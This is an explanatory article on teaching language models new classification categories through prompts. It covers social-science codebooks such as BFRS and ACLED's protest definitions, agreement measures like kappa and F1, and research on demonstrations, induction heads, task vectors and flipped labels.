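# In-context learning for new classification concepts, and its limits for fine-grained labels

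## What does it mean to teach a model a classification concept in a prompt?

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or news reports into riots, assassinations and terrorist attacks. For years the standard way to automate this was to have people sort thousands of texts by hand and then train a model on the results. With a large language model, a researcher can instead describe the categories in ordinary prose, perhaps add a few correctly sorted texts, and ask which category a new text belongs to. The model usually gives a sensible-looking answer, even though nobody has trained it for that particular job. But the researcher may mean something quite specific by "riot", while the word appears often in the model's training text, where most writers used it more loosely.

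### A frozen model and a prompt

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Training begins with pretraining on a large body of general text and, for most models now in use, continues with further rounds that make the model better at following instructions. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model is called "frozen". A user supplies a text prompt, and the model extends it one token at a time.

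A language model can classify text using only next-word prediction. If the prompt lists some categories and ends with a news story and the word "Label:", a category name is a very likely continuation, and that name is the model's label for the story.

Teaching a model a classification concept in a prompt is a form of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task using what its prompt contains, with no change to its weights. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one that resembles something in its training data, and they meant the term to cover both. The difference matters for an expert's categories, because a model that could only recognise familiar tasks would do well at telling good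 film reviews from bad ones but poorly on a category that a research team made up last year.

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning, the older method, changes the model's weights. An engineer runs labelled texts through the model, measures how far its predictions are from the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. Brown and colleagues report that this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. A researcher who decides halfway through a project that labour strikes should count as protests can edit one sentence of a prompt, but with a fine-tuned model they would have to relabel the training texts and train again. However, because a prompt doesn't change the weights, the full instructions have to accompany every batch of texts.

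GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, could already attempt tasks from a prompt alone, but it scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, far behind fine-tuned models. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues added scale and a systematic comparison of three set-ups. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no labelled examples, which are called demonstrations. A one-shot prompt contains one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt contains a handful or a few dozen. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several, while the best fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory scored 60.5%. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 reached 29.9% with several demonstrations, below the fine-tuned model's 36.6%.

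Those scores are from 2020 and measure question answering, not text classification. The limit on prompt length was also much lower then. GPT-3's context window, the maximum length of text it could process at once, was 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Windows have since grown, and two of the small open models that *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) tested on social-science categories accepted 128,000 tokens. Longer windows made many-shot prompting possible, with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, and made room for long written definitions. One of the instruction documents in the 2024 tests was 2,083 tokens long by the count of Meta's Llama model, enough to fill GPT-3's whole window and leave no room for a text to classify.

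A language model generates text, so using one as a classifier requires a method for getting a label from it. For multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues computed the probability GPT-3 assigned to each permitted answer as a continuation of the prompt, adjusted for length so that long answers were not at a disadvantage, and chose the highest-scoring answer. For two-way choices, they also gave the options meaningful names, "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0. These names evidently carried information that the model could use. Halterman and Keith instead let the model write freely and took the first permitted label that appeared in its output.

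### Label names, definitions and demonstrations

A prompt can convey a category in three ways, and much of the research tests what changes when one of them is added or removed.

A prompt can convey a classification concept through a label name, a definition or demonstrations. A label name takes the least effort to write. Listing "RIOT" as an option invokes the meaning the model learned for that word in pretraining, called its label prior. A definition states the category in prose, ideally with rules about what it includes and excludes. Demonstrations give examples of the category, and they also convey requirements that nobody thought to write down. Brown and colleagues found this with LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. A language model has no way to know that the answer should be exactly one word, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations.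 GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% with one fill-in-the-blank demonstration and 86.4% with several.

Social scientists normally put definitions and examples together in a codebook, a document that defines each category, with inclusion and exclusion rules, so that several people can sort texts in the same way. A codebook on political violence in Pakistan shows how exacting these can be. Bueno de Mesquita, Fair and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring political violence in Pakistan*, describe a dataset known as BFRS, which covers 28,731 violent incidents between 1988 and 2011. Their coders found the incidents in the newspaper *Dawn* and gave each one of 12 types. Two of the types are "riot" and "violent political demonstration". Halterman and Keith rearranged the codebook into a prompt. Shortened and reworded, with the other ten types left out, it goes like this:

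> **Task.** You are an expert political scientist sorting news from Pakistan. Read the definitions and the story, then give the one label that fits best.
>
> **RIOT.** *Definition:* sizeable groups clash violently, or a crowd that gathered informally turns violent. *Clarification:* neither side may be a state force, but if one event leads to two or more clashes, it is still a riot even if police take part. *Does not count:* clashes between police and students of the Lal Masjid, a mosque. *Example:* members of one student federation suffer bullet wounds in a fight with a rival federation. *Counter-example:* a mob beats up police who have raided a gambling den. This is a violent political demonstration.
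>
> **VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION.** *Definition:* a crowd mobilises over a political event and violence occurs at some point. *Clarification:* either the crowd or the police may start it. *Does not count:* a fight between two non-state groups, which is a riot. *Example:* schoolchildren and armed supporters of the group Lashkar-i-Islam storm a bazaar and burn checkposts. *Counter-example:* rivals kill a man and injure his brother over land. This is a riot.
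>
> **Story.** Shia schoolboys demonstrate for the release of a student whom the Rangers have detained. After talks with the police, they are about to go home when they run into Rangers at a barricade. Scuffles and gunfire follow.
>
> **Reminder.** Write only the label.

The Rangers are a paramilitary force of the Pakistani state, so the correct label under the codebook is a violent political demonstration. Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, gave that answer. It also added a justification despite the reminder, so the researchers needed a rule for extracting the label from the output.

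BFRS separates "riot" from "violent political demonstration" mainly by whether the police are involved, which doesn't match how people ordinarily use these terms. If a mob attacks officers outside a gambling den, most newspaper readers would call it a riot and few would see any politics in it, but in BFRS it is a violent political demonstration. BFRS also counts a killing over a land dispute as a riot, though hardly anyone would describe it that way. These two categories are fine-grained labels, meaning categories separated from their neighbours by a narrow, often specialist, distinction.

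The example also shows why demonstrations and definitions are not interchangeable. If the prompt contained only the gambling-den story and its label, the label could apply because the victims were police, because the mob was angry about a raid, or because there was a mob at all. The sentence about state forces shows which of these rules is the right one. How faithfully models apply such a sentence has to be tested separately.

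The term "zero-shot" is used loosely. Halterman and Keith call the prompt above zero-shot because they added no labelled texts of their own, but the BFRS codebook already includes examples. Published "zero-shot" results can therefore include a demonstration or two per category, so it is worth checking what each prompt contained before comparing results.

### One word, several concepts

Political scientists have a vocabulary for this problem. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels from an idea to a dataset. The background concept is all the meanings that people associate with a term. The systematized concept is the specific meaning that a researcher or team adopts, usually through an explicit definition. Indicators are procedures for scoring cases, and the fourth level is the scores themselves. Moving from the background concept to the systematized one is called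 conceptualization, and moving from there to a scoring procedure is called operationalization. Researchers also work backward, often revising the definition when scores look odd.

The top step is trivial for a concept like "triangle", which everyone systematizes in the same way. "Democracy" is at the other extreme. Adcock and Collier think a researcher has to choose how to systematize it, within limits, and justify the choice by the study's aims rather than by what the word really means. They therefore consider a measurement valid when its scores can be interpreted in terms of the systematized concept. Whether that concept was a good choice is a separate question, and confusing the two is unproductive.

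In prompt-based classification, the codebook defines the systematized concept, and the frozen model and its prompt together form the scoring procedure. The risk is that the model will score texts by the background concept it absorbed in pretraining rather than the systematized concept in the codebook.

"Protest" is the standard example, because several large projects have defined it systematically and no two definitions agree. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four of these projects. Automatic Content Extraction (ACE) was a programme for extracting events from text by computer. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) records political violence and demonstrations around the world. CAMEO is a coding scheme behind several machine-made event datasets. The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) tracks political gatherings in the United States. The table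 combines the paper's comparison with the wording of the codebooks.

| Does it count as a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | No, "a large number" | No, three or more | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Protesters turn violent | Yes, riots included | No, a separate "Riots" type | Yes, as a subclass | Yes, unless harming people is the main tactic |
| Labour strike | Yes | Only alongside a demonstration | Yes, as a subclass | Until April 2023 |
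| Hunger strike | No rule | No, if an individual act | Yes, as a subclass | No rule |
| Online event | Probably not | No | No rule | Yes |
| Gathering in favour of a policy | No rule | No | No, a form of cooperation | Yes, as a "rally" |

Halterman and Keith offer a test sentence, "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses". How each project would label it depends on context the sentence leaves out, so suppose the youths are a few dozen anti-capitalist protesters and the shops belong to a chain they object to.

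ACLED's *Codebook* puts this event under "Riots" rather than protests, because it classifies three or more people who destroy property as rioters. CAMEO counts it as a protest. Parus Analytics' *14*, the protest chapter in an online copy of that scheme, has a subclass called "protest violently, riot" for such events, though coders must file violence against people elsewhere. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)* classify it as a "direct action" and list breaking a Starbucks window as an example. The event stays in the dataset, for which "protest" is the project's shorthand, but it is never labeled a "riot" because the Consortium considers the term pejorative. ACE counts the event if a few dozen people are "a large number", but its definition does not specify whether they are.

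So the same sentence is coded as a protest, a riot and a direct action, and none of the coders has made a mistake, because the correct label depends on the codebook. Codebooks differ on more than borderline cases. CAMEO puts riots and violent political demonstrations into a single class, while BFRS separates them. The rules for a single dataset can also change. For example, the Crowd Counting Consortium data included labour strikes in March 2023 but not in May.

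Halterman and Keith sort definitions into three types by how precisely they specify a concept. The least precise is the label alone, as in "Is this a protest?", and using it assumes that the meaning is obvious. A dictionary definition adds a general description. Theirs comes from the lexical database WordNet, which defines a protest as "a public (often organized) manifestation of dissent". A stipulative definition sets what a word means for one project. ACLED, for example, defines a protest as an in-person public demonstration by at least three people who do not themselves use violence, though others may use it against them. Unlike WordNet's definition, this specifies whether people must attend in person, how many are needed, and whether they can be violent.

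People who code texts by hand tend to force researchers to stipulate a definition. Given only the word "protest", they ask whether strikes count and how many people it takes. A model given only that word labels every text without asking. Halterman and Keith call this silent failure, and they find that some published research leaves definitions out. In one 2024 test of language models on 25 social-science benchmarks, for instance, the prompts mostly omitted class definitions. Scores from such a test measure how well a model's label prior matches the researchers' categories, so they are weak evidence about whether the model can learn a new category.

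A wrong label can come from an incomplete definition (a conceptualization error) or from misapplying an adequate one (an operationalization error). If the codebook never mentions violence, for example, labeling a riot as a peaceful protest is a conceptualization error. A better model makes fewer operationalization errors but doesn't reduce conceptualization errors, which can bias the statistics researchers build on the labels. The distinction assumes that each text has one right label once the codebook is complete. Halterman and Keith state this assumption and set aside tasks where the judgement is subjective.

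By their standard, a codebook is complete if experts in the field find every aspect they consider relevant in it, and if two experts working separately with only the codebook agree almost perfectly.

### Measuring agreement

For rare categories, the percentage of items on which two coders agree is badly misleading. Suppose two coders look for riots in 100 news reports. Each marks 7 reports as riots, but only 2 reports are marked by both. Neither coder marks 88 of the reports, so they agree on 90 out of 100. Yet when one coder marks a report as a riot, the other agrees only 2 times in 7.

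Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If each coder handed out "riot" at random to 7% of reports, both would say "riot" with probability 0.07 × 0.07, about 0.005, and both would say "not a riot" with probability 0.93 × 0.93, about 0.865. Chance agreement is the sum, about 87%. Kappa is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

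kappa = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The figure of 0.23 uses the unrounded 0.8698. A coder who never marks anything as a riot agrees with the first coder on 93 reports, more than the diligent colleague does, but gets a kappa of exactly 0.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, where chance means drawing pairs at random from all the labels pooled together. Of the 200 labels here, 14 are "riot", so two drawn at random differ about 13.1% of the time. The coders differ on 10% of reports, so alpha is 1 − 0.100/0.131, or about 0.24. With two coders and complete data, the two measures are usually close, but alpha also handles larger teams and missing labels.

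Kappa and alpha measure agreement between coders of equal standing, but tests of language models more often use the human-assigned label as the reference and score the model on matching it. Precision is the share of the texts the model put in a category that have that reference label. Recall is the share of the texts with that reference label that the model put in the category. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. If the first coder's labels are the reference and the second coder is a model, precision and recall for "riot" are both 2/7, so F1 is 0.29.

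Reference labels also have weaknesses, since the people who assigned them may have known things that are not in the text. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe an example from BFRS. A December 1995 report mentioned armed youths who fled from police into a private school. Coders in Lahore, who read the newspaper day by day, could tell that this was part of the state's campaign against militias tied to the MQM party, but a second team in Chicago, which checked a random sample of weeks, could not. A model with a single report in its prompt has even less context than the Chicago team.

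With more than two categories, researchers have to combine several F1 scores into one, and the method they choose affects the result. Halterman and Keith report weighted F1, which averages the scores in proportion to how many texts each category has. In the riot example, F1 is 0.29 for "riot" and 0.95 for "not a riot". The weighted average is 0.90 because 93 of the 100 texts are in the easy category. Macro F1, the plain average of the two scores, is 0.62.

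## What happens inside the model when it reads labelled examples?

Brown and colleagues left open whether demonstrations teach a model a new task or only help it identify one it already knows. Since then, some researchers have compared models' answers with those of an ideal statistical learner, or corrupted the demonstrations to see which parts matter. Others have traced the computation through the network and switched off parts of it.

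### Choosing among familiar tasks

GPT-3 can learn from examples in its prompt, although nobody trained it to do so. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose that this ability may be a by-product of learning to predict coherent text. A biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model predicts the next word well only if it infers early on what kind of document it is reading. A prompt full of examples calls for the same inference. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish".

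Slightly simplified, their account is Bayes' rule:

p(label | prompt) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> p(label | new text, θ) × p(θ | prompt)

p(θ | prompt) ∝ p(θ) × p(prompt | θ)

The sum runs over every candidate task θ. Xie and colleagues call θ a "latent concept", meaning something like a type of document, not a category such as "riot". The prior p(θ) reflects how common the task was in pretraining, and p(prompt | θ) is the probability of the demonstrations and the new text if θ is the task. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to 1. The predicted label is an average of what every candidate task would predict, with most of the weight on common tasks that fit the demonstrations.

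Suppose there are only two candidate tasks, "name, then occupation" with a prior probability of 80% and "name, then nationality" with 20%. Suppose also that each nationality in the prompt is ten times as probable under the second task as under the first. One demonstration then raises the probability of the nationality task from 20% to 71%, and a second raises it to 96%.

Prompts made of labelled examples differ from most documents, since a biography seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that in-context learning can work despite these jumps in a simplified setting, where a mixture of hidden Markov models (random processes that step between unseen states and emit a word at each) generates all the pretraining text. As demonstrations accumulate, the prediction converges on the right one, provided each demonstration supplies more evidence about the task than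 the joins between demonstrations take away. Longer demonstrations supply more evidence, and part of it comes from the texts themselves, whatever their labels.

They then created these conditions by generating about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five latent concepts, and trained small models on it. With 64 demonstrations, accuracy in one setting rose from 60% for a transformer with 29 million parameters to 85% for one with 115 million. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were absent from the training text. The formula predicts this, since a task with a prior of zero keeps a weight of zero however well it fits the examples. If this account were complete, a model could not learn a category that a research team invented last year from examples in the prompt, unless something in pretraining already made the same distinction.

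Real pretraining text contains far more than five concepts, and a new category may be a new combination of old ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could extrapolate by recombining familiar parts. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey, describes later theoretical work in which transformers mimic a Bayesian predictor and still generalise to classes of function absent from pretraining. *Beyond the Black Box* (Dalal and Misra, 2024) extends the idea of Bayesian updating from demonstrations to text generation in general.

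We can partly test whether real models are Bayesian without looking inside them. When the order of observations carries no information, as with patients in a drug trial, a Bayesian learner that has seen 50 patients can forecast the 51st directly, or it can first generate several imaginary patients, add them to its data and then forecast. Averaged over many runs, the two forecasts must agree, because the imaginary patients contain no new information. This is called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested it on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, using artificial coin flips, numbers from a bell curve and short records of symptoms and diseases.

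With 50 real coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian learner, though GPT-4 mostly did not. Deviations were more frequent with 100 generated flips. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other tests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty should shrink at a known rate as data accumulate, but the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

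Falck and colleagues' argument rules out a learner that ignores the order of its demonstrations. It is weaker against the version Xie and colleagues proposed, in which the model processes the prompt as a continuous document and order matters. In Xie and colleagues' synthetic data, reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. "Prior times fit" may still roughly describe which tasks the model favours. But the probability a model assigns to "riot" is not a coherent degree of confidence, at least in the models from 2020 to 2023 that Falck and colleagues tested.

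### Recognising a task and learning one

Correct labels may hardly be necessary if the texts in a prompt already reveal the task. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* on 26 datasets, including sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and question answering. They gave each model 16 demonstrations, then replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same list. They used six models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, and ran each with two scoring methods. In nearly every case the score fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice ones.

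Other changes did more harm. Swapping the input texts for random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Swapping the label names for random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. Demonstrations with only texts or only labels did about as badly as no demonstrations. So the models benefited considerably from seeing what the texts looked like, which answers were possible and how texts and labels were laid out together.

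Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels, the models were not learning new tasks, and that in-context learning might not work where pretraining had not already supplied that correspondence. This would be a serious problem for anyone using in-context learning to apply an expert's codebook. But their datasets were established benchmarks, mostly on distinctions that are common in text, and a model that can already tell praise from complaint has little need of labels. There was also an exception to the average result. On Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points.

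Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that ordinary demonstrations mix together. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the prompt and applying what pretraining supplied. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from texts to labels. Their experiment isolates each by changing only the labels and the surrounding instructions:

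| Setting | A glowing film review gets | A scathing one gets | Ability the score reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | "positive" | "negative" | Both |
| Random | Either label, by chance | Either label, by chance | Task recognition |
| Abstract | An arbitrary symbol, such as 1 | Another symbol, such as 0 | Task learning |

In the abstract setting, they removed all wording that hinted at the task and randomly chose new label symbols for every test item, because even "0" is associated with "negative" in pretraining text. They tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets.

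Models of all sizes showed task recognition, but it barely improved with more weights or more demonstrations. With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points better than guessing. Task learning improved with both model size and the number of demonstrations. Small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations with abstract labels, while OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 matched their gold-label scores with 16. This also explains much of what Min and colleagues found, since most of their models had 13 billion weights or fewer.

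A model that learns to write "1" for favourable reviews has only learned a new name for a distinction it already knew. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may map the pattern in the demonstrations back onto concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. Their results on harder tasks fit that reading. With abstract labels, performance rose much more slowly on natural language inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment.

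Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, used a task closer to one that no model could have seen. They collected private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who had written each one. The pretraining data could not have contained labelled examples of these two people's texting habits, yet every model they tried except one small Falcon model did better than chance, and larger LLaMA-2 models did better than smaller ones. The result refutes the strongest reading of Min and colleagues. The success is modest, though, because beating chance on a two-way choice is far below what a codebook requires. Language models also already represent the cues involved, such as punctuation or favourite phrases, so the demonstrations only had to attach them to two names.

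Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label experiment, recording how much probability the model gave to the correct label as well as whether it picked that label. Accuracy often barely changed while the probability dropped considerably. LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, got worse on all nine tasks. Kossen and colleagues attribute the earlier null result partly to using only 16 demonstrations, since random labels do more harm as a prompt grows longer. Pretraining still influenced the models' predictions, and when the demonstrations swapped "positive" and "negative", the models followed the swap only weakly.

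The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both during pretraining and found that they compete, and that models with more competition do worse at in-context learning overall. An adaptive combination of two small models outperformed a single model more than twice the size.

### Induction heads, label anchors and task vectors

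The experiments so far look only at the prompts a model receives and the labels it outputs. These models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and update it layer by layer. Information passes between tokens only through attention heads. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token, mixes their contents in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's vector. A demonstration can therefore affect the final label only through attention heads.

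Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified a kind of attention head, the induction head, that could let a model use labelled examples. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the induction head raises the probability of B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies some information about each token into the vector of the next token. The induction head uses that information to find B, the token after the earlier A, and copies it forward. The mechanism works even on random tokens that never occurred together in pretraining, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases.

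Classification needs a looser form of matching, because a new story about a riot doesn't repeat an old one word for word. Olsson and colleagues propose that similar heads can match items that are alike but not identical. Such a head would find the demonstration most similar to the new story and copy its label. This would work for a new concept too, provided that the model represents stories in the same category similarly. But in BFRS, the dataset on political violence in Pakistan, a land-dispute killing and a clash between student federations are both riots, though they may have little else in common.

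Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 experiments that disabled individual heads. They found that induction heads form at the same point in training that in-context learning suddenly improves, and that removing them from small models greatly reduces it. They describe their evidence for large models as only correlational. They also measured in-context learning as the gain in predicting the 500th token of a text over the 50th, which is quite different from sorting news reports. Later work gives causal evidence for somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it had some other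 way of doing the task.

Research on real classification benchmarks suggests that information from the examples collects at the label words. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J on classifying sentiment, question types, news topics and emotions. In the early layers, each label word in the prompt gathers information from the demonstration text before it. In the later layers, the final position, where the answer will appear, draws on those label words. Blocking the flow into the label words changed the models' answers drastically when done in the first five layers, but had little effect in the last five. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations with only the internal vectors for the label words and formatting, average accuracy fell from 56.8% to 55.6% for GPT-J and from 51.9% to 45.0% for GPT2-XL.

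This suggests one reason why models confuse neighbouring categories. In the anchor account, the probability of label i is roughly proportional to exp(q · k<sub>i</sub> / √d), where q is a vector computed at the answer position, k<sub>i</sub> is one computed at the label word, and d is their length. The odds between two labels are therefore

p(i) / p(j) ≈ exp(q · (k<sub>i</sub> − k<sub>j</sub>) / √d)

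If the two label vectors are nearly the same, the exponent is close to zero and the odds are close to even, whatever the new text contains. On the question-type benchmark, the method correctly identified "description" and "entity" as the pair that GPT2-XL confused most. "Riot" and "violent political demonstration" seem likely to be confused in the same way, though Wang and colleagues did not test such labels. Results from a model that is right about half the time are also weak evidence about one that is right nine times in ten.

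Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model can compress a set of demonstrations into a single vector. For example, given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model answers "Yellow". To isolate the rule, they ran the model on the demonstrations followed by an irrelevant query, such as "Plum →", and saved the vector at the last arrow at an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector at that layer with the saved one. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of an ordinary prompt. With neither the demonstrations nor the saved vector, accuracy was 10 to 20%.

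The researchers also inserted a vector that conflicted with the prompt. The demonstrations showed the task "give the next letter", but the vector encoded "make it a capital", and the model capitalised 77% of the time. It was relying mainly on the compressed task in the vector, even though the examples were still in the prompt.

It is less clear what the vector contains. Hendel and colleagues projected theirs onto the model's vocabulary, a technique called the logit lens, and sometimes found words that described the task, such as "English" for translation from French. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues (2023) argue that similar vectors refer to functions rather than list words to favour. Adding one at a late layer does almost nothing, which they explain by saying that the remaining layers have to carry out the function. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026)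 gives their view some support. In an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model, the vector for "name the first letter" scored 1.00 at producing the right behaviour, while the logit lens scored 0.08 at reading out the answer.

If demonstrations mostly select a function that the later layers can already perform, then "sort by whether state forces took part" should be easy to evoke, but a rule with three exceptions and a reference to a local mosque may not be. Hendel and colleagues warn that their tasks were simple, with one-token answers, and that complex ones may need more than a single vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination, or weighted sum, of the demonstrations. A sum preserves what the examples share but tends to blur the details that distinguish them, so it is a poor way to store an exclusion clause. Nobody in this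 line of work has tested this on a codebook.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a criterion for such a trial. A task vector has formed if inserting it into a prompt without demonstrations works nearly as well as the demonstrations, and clearly better than no demonstrations. For an invented category, this would show whether the model had built a reusable rule or was still comparing cases with the examples in the prompt. A model may also form the right answer but not output it. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found that when every demonstration carries the same label, a Llama model with 1 billion weights encodes the correct answer in its middle layers and then overrides it.

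### Implicit gradient descent

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. Several groups have proposed that a model with frozen weights does something equivalent as it reads the demonstrations, as if it were training a small temporary model on them.

Describe each demonstration by a vector of features x<sub>i</sub> and a label y<sub>i</sub>, say +1 for a riot and −1 for anything else. A linear classifier scores a new text x as w · x, where w is its set of weights. Start with w at zero and take one gradient step of size η on the squared error, ½ Σ (w · x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)². The gradient at zero is −Σ y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, so the step gives

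w = η Σ y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>

and the score for the new text is

w · x = η Σ y<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> · x)

The last expression is a vote in which each demonstration contributes its label, weighted by how similar its text is to the new one. An attention head computes weighted sums of this form (with an extra rescaling of the weights), so a single layer can produce the same answer as a training step without changing its own parameters. This vote is also close to what a loose induction head does, and to the account in which label words act as anchors. These accounts differ more in terminology than in the computation they describe.

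According to Hendel and colleagues, the main evidence that in-context learning resembles gradient descent comes from studies by Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues, who trained transformers from scratch to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. The evidence for language models is weaker. Pan and colleagues report that Dai and colleagues found similarities between in-context learning and ordinary fine-tuning on real classification datasets. But Kossen and colleagues judged in 2023 that the case for general-purpose learning algorithms in actual language models was still largely theoretical, and their own results count against a close match with gradient descent. One full gradient step treats every demonstration alike, whatever its position, but their models gave more weight to demonstrations near the end of the prompt.

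This account offers the most hope for learning new concepts, because the model doesn't need to have seen the category before, only to have features that can separate it from its neighbours. For "riot" in BFRS, the model's representation of a story must encode whether a state force was one of the parties, and the labelled examples must give that feature more weight than the crowd, the anger and the broken windows. Half a dozen stories in which the police appear only in the violent political demonstrations might be enough. If the stories also differ in length, region or the newspaper's tone, those differences will affect the vote too.

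## Can a prompt change what a label already means to the model?

A model learns a meaning for a category's name in pretraining, and this label prior can conflict with the examples in a prompt. The BFRS codebook, for instance, requires the label "riot" for a killing over a land dispute. If reading a prompt works like a small training run, enough labelled stories should still teach the model any category whose features it can represent. To test whether the examples or the prior is stronger, researchers exaggerate the conflict. They reverse the labels, so that positive film reviews are labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive", or they replace the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar".

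### Flipped and meaningless labels

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested both on five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. The largest model had 540 billion weights. The tasks included film-review sentiment, hate speech and financial news, with 16 demonstrations per category. In the flipped condition, they reversed the labels in the demonstrations but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flip would score below 50%.

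The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Reversing every one of its original answers would have given 9.7%, so the model followed the demonstrations most of the time. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, never fell below chance. Flipped demonstrations could make these models disregard a label's old meaning but couldn't teach them the new one. The smallest models hardly changed their answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a label's meaning emerges with scale.

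Almost every model did better with meaningless labels, such as "foo" and "bar", than with flipped ones. For text-curie-001, a mid-sized model, the difference on film reviews was 74 percentage points. Large models lost little accuracy when "foo" and "bar" replaced the real names, while small models lost a lot. On the hate-speech task, the two smaller Codex models did little better than guessing, and the largest got more than 80% right. Numbers, letters and names of fruit worked about as well as "foo" and "bar". This suggests that a researcher whose category has a misleading everyday name might do better to give it a neutral code, although the model would then lose any useful information in the name.

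Some of this success is only renaming, as with the arbitrary symbols that Pan and colleagues used. When Wei and colleagues scrambled the texts by swapping every word for another, even the largest models did no better than chance on almost every task. In another of their tasks, each example was a list of 16 numbers, and the label depended on whether a weighted sum of those numbers, with hidden weights, passed a threshold. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones beat it by at most 9. So the largest model could learn something from the examples alone, though no model beat a standard statistical classifier.

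Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model better at following requests, made PaLM better at picking up new labels but more attached to the meanings of old ones. With 8 billion weights, the tuned version, Flan-PaLM, beat PaLM by 9.6 points on meaningless labels. With flipped labels, accuracy below guessing shows that a model is following the prompt rather than the labels' usual meanings. Plain PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below guessing. This matters because most people who label texts by prompt use instruction-tuned models.

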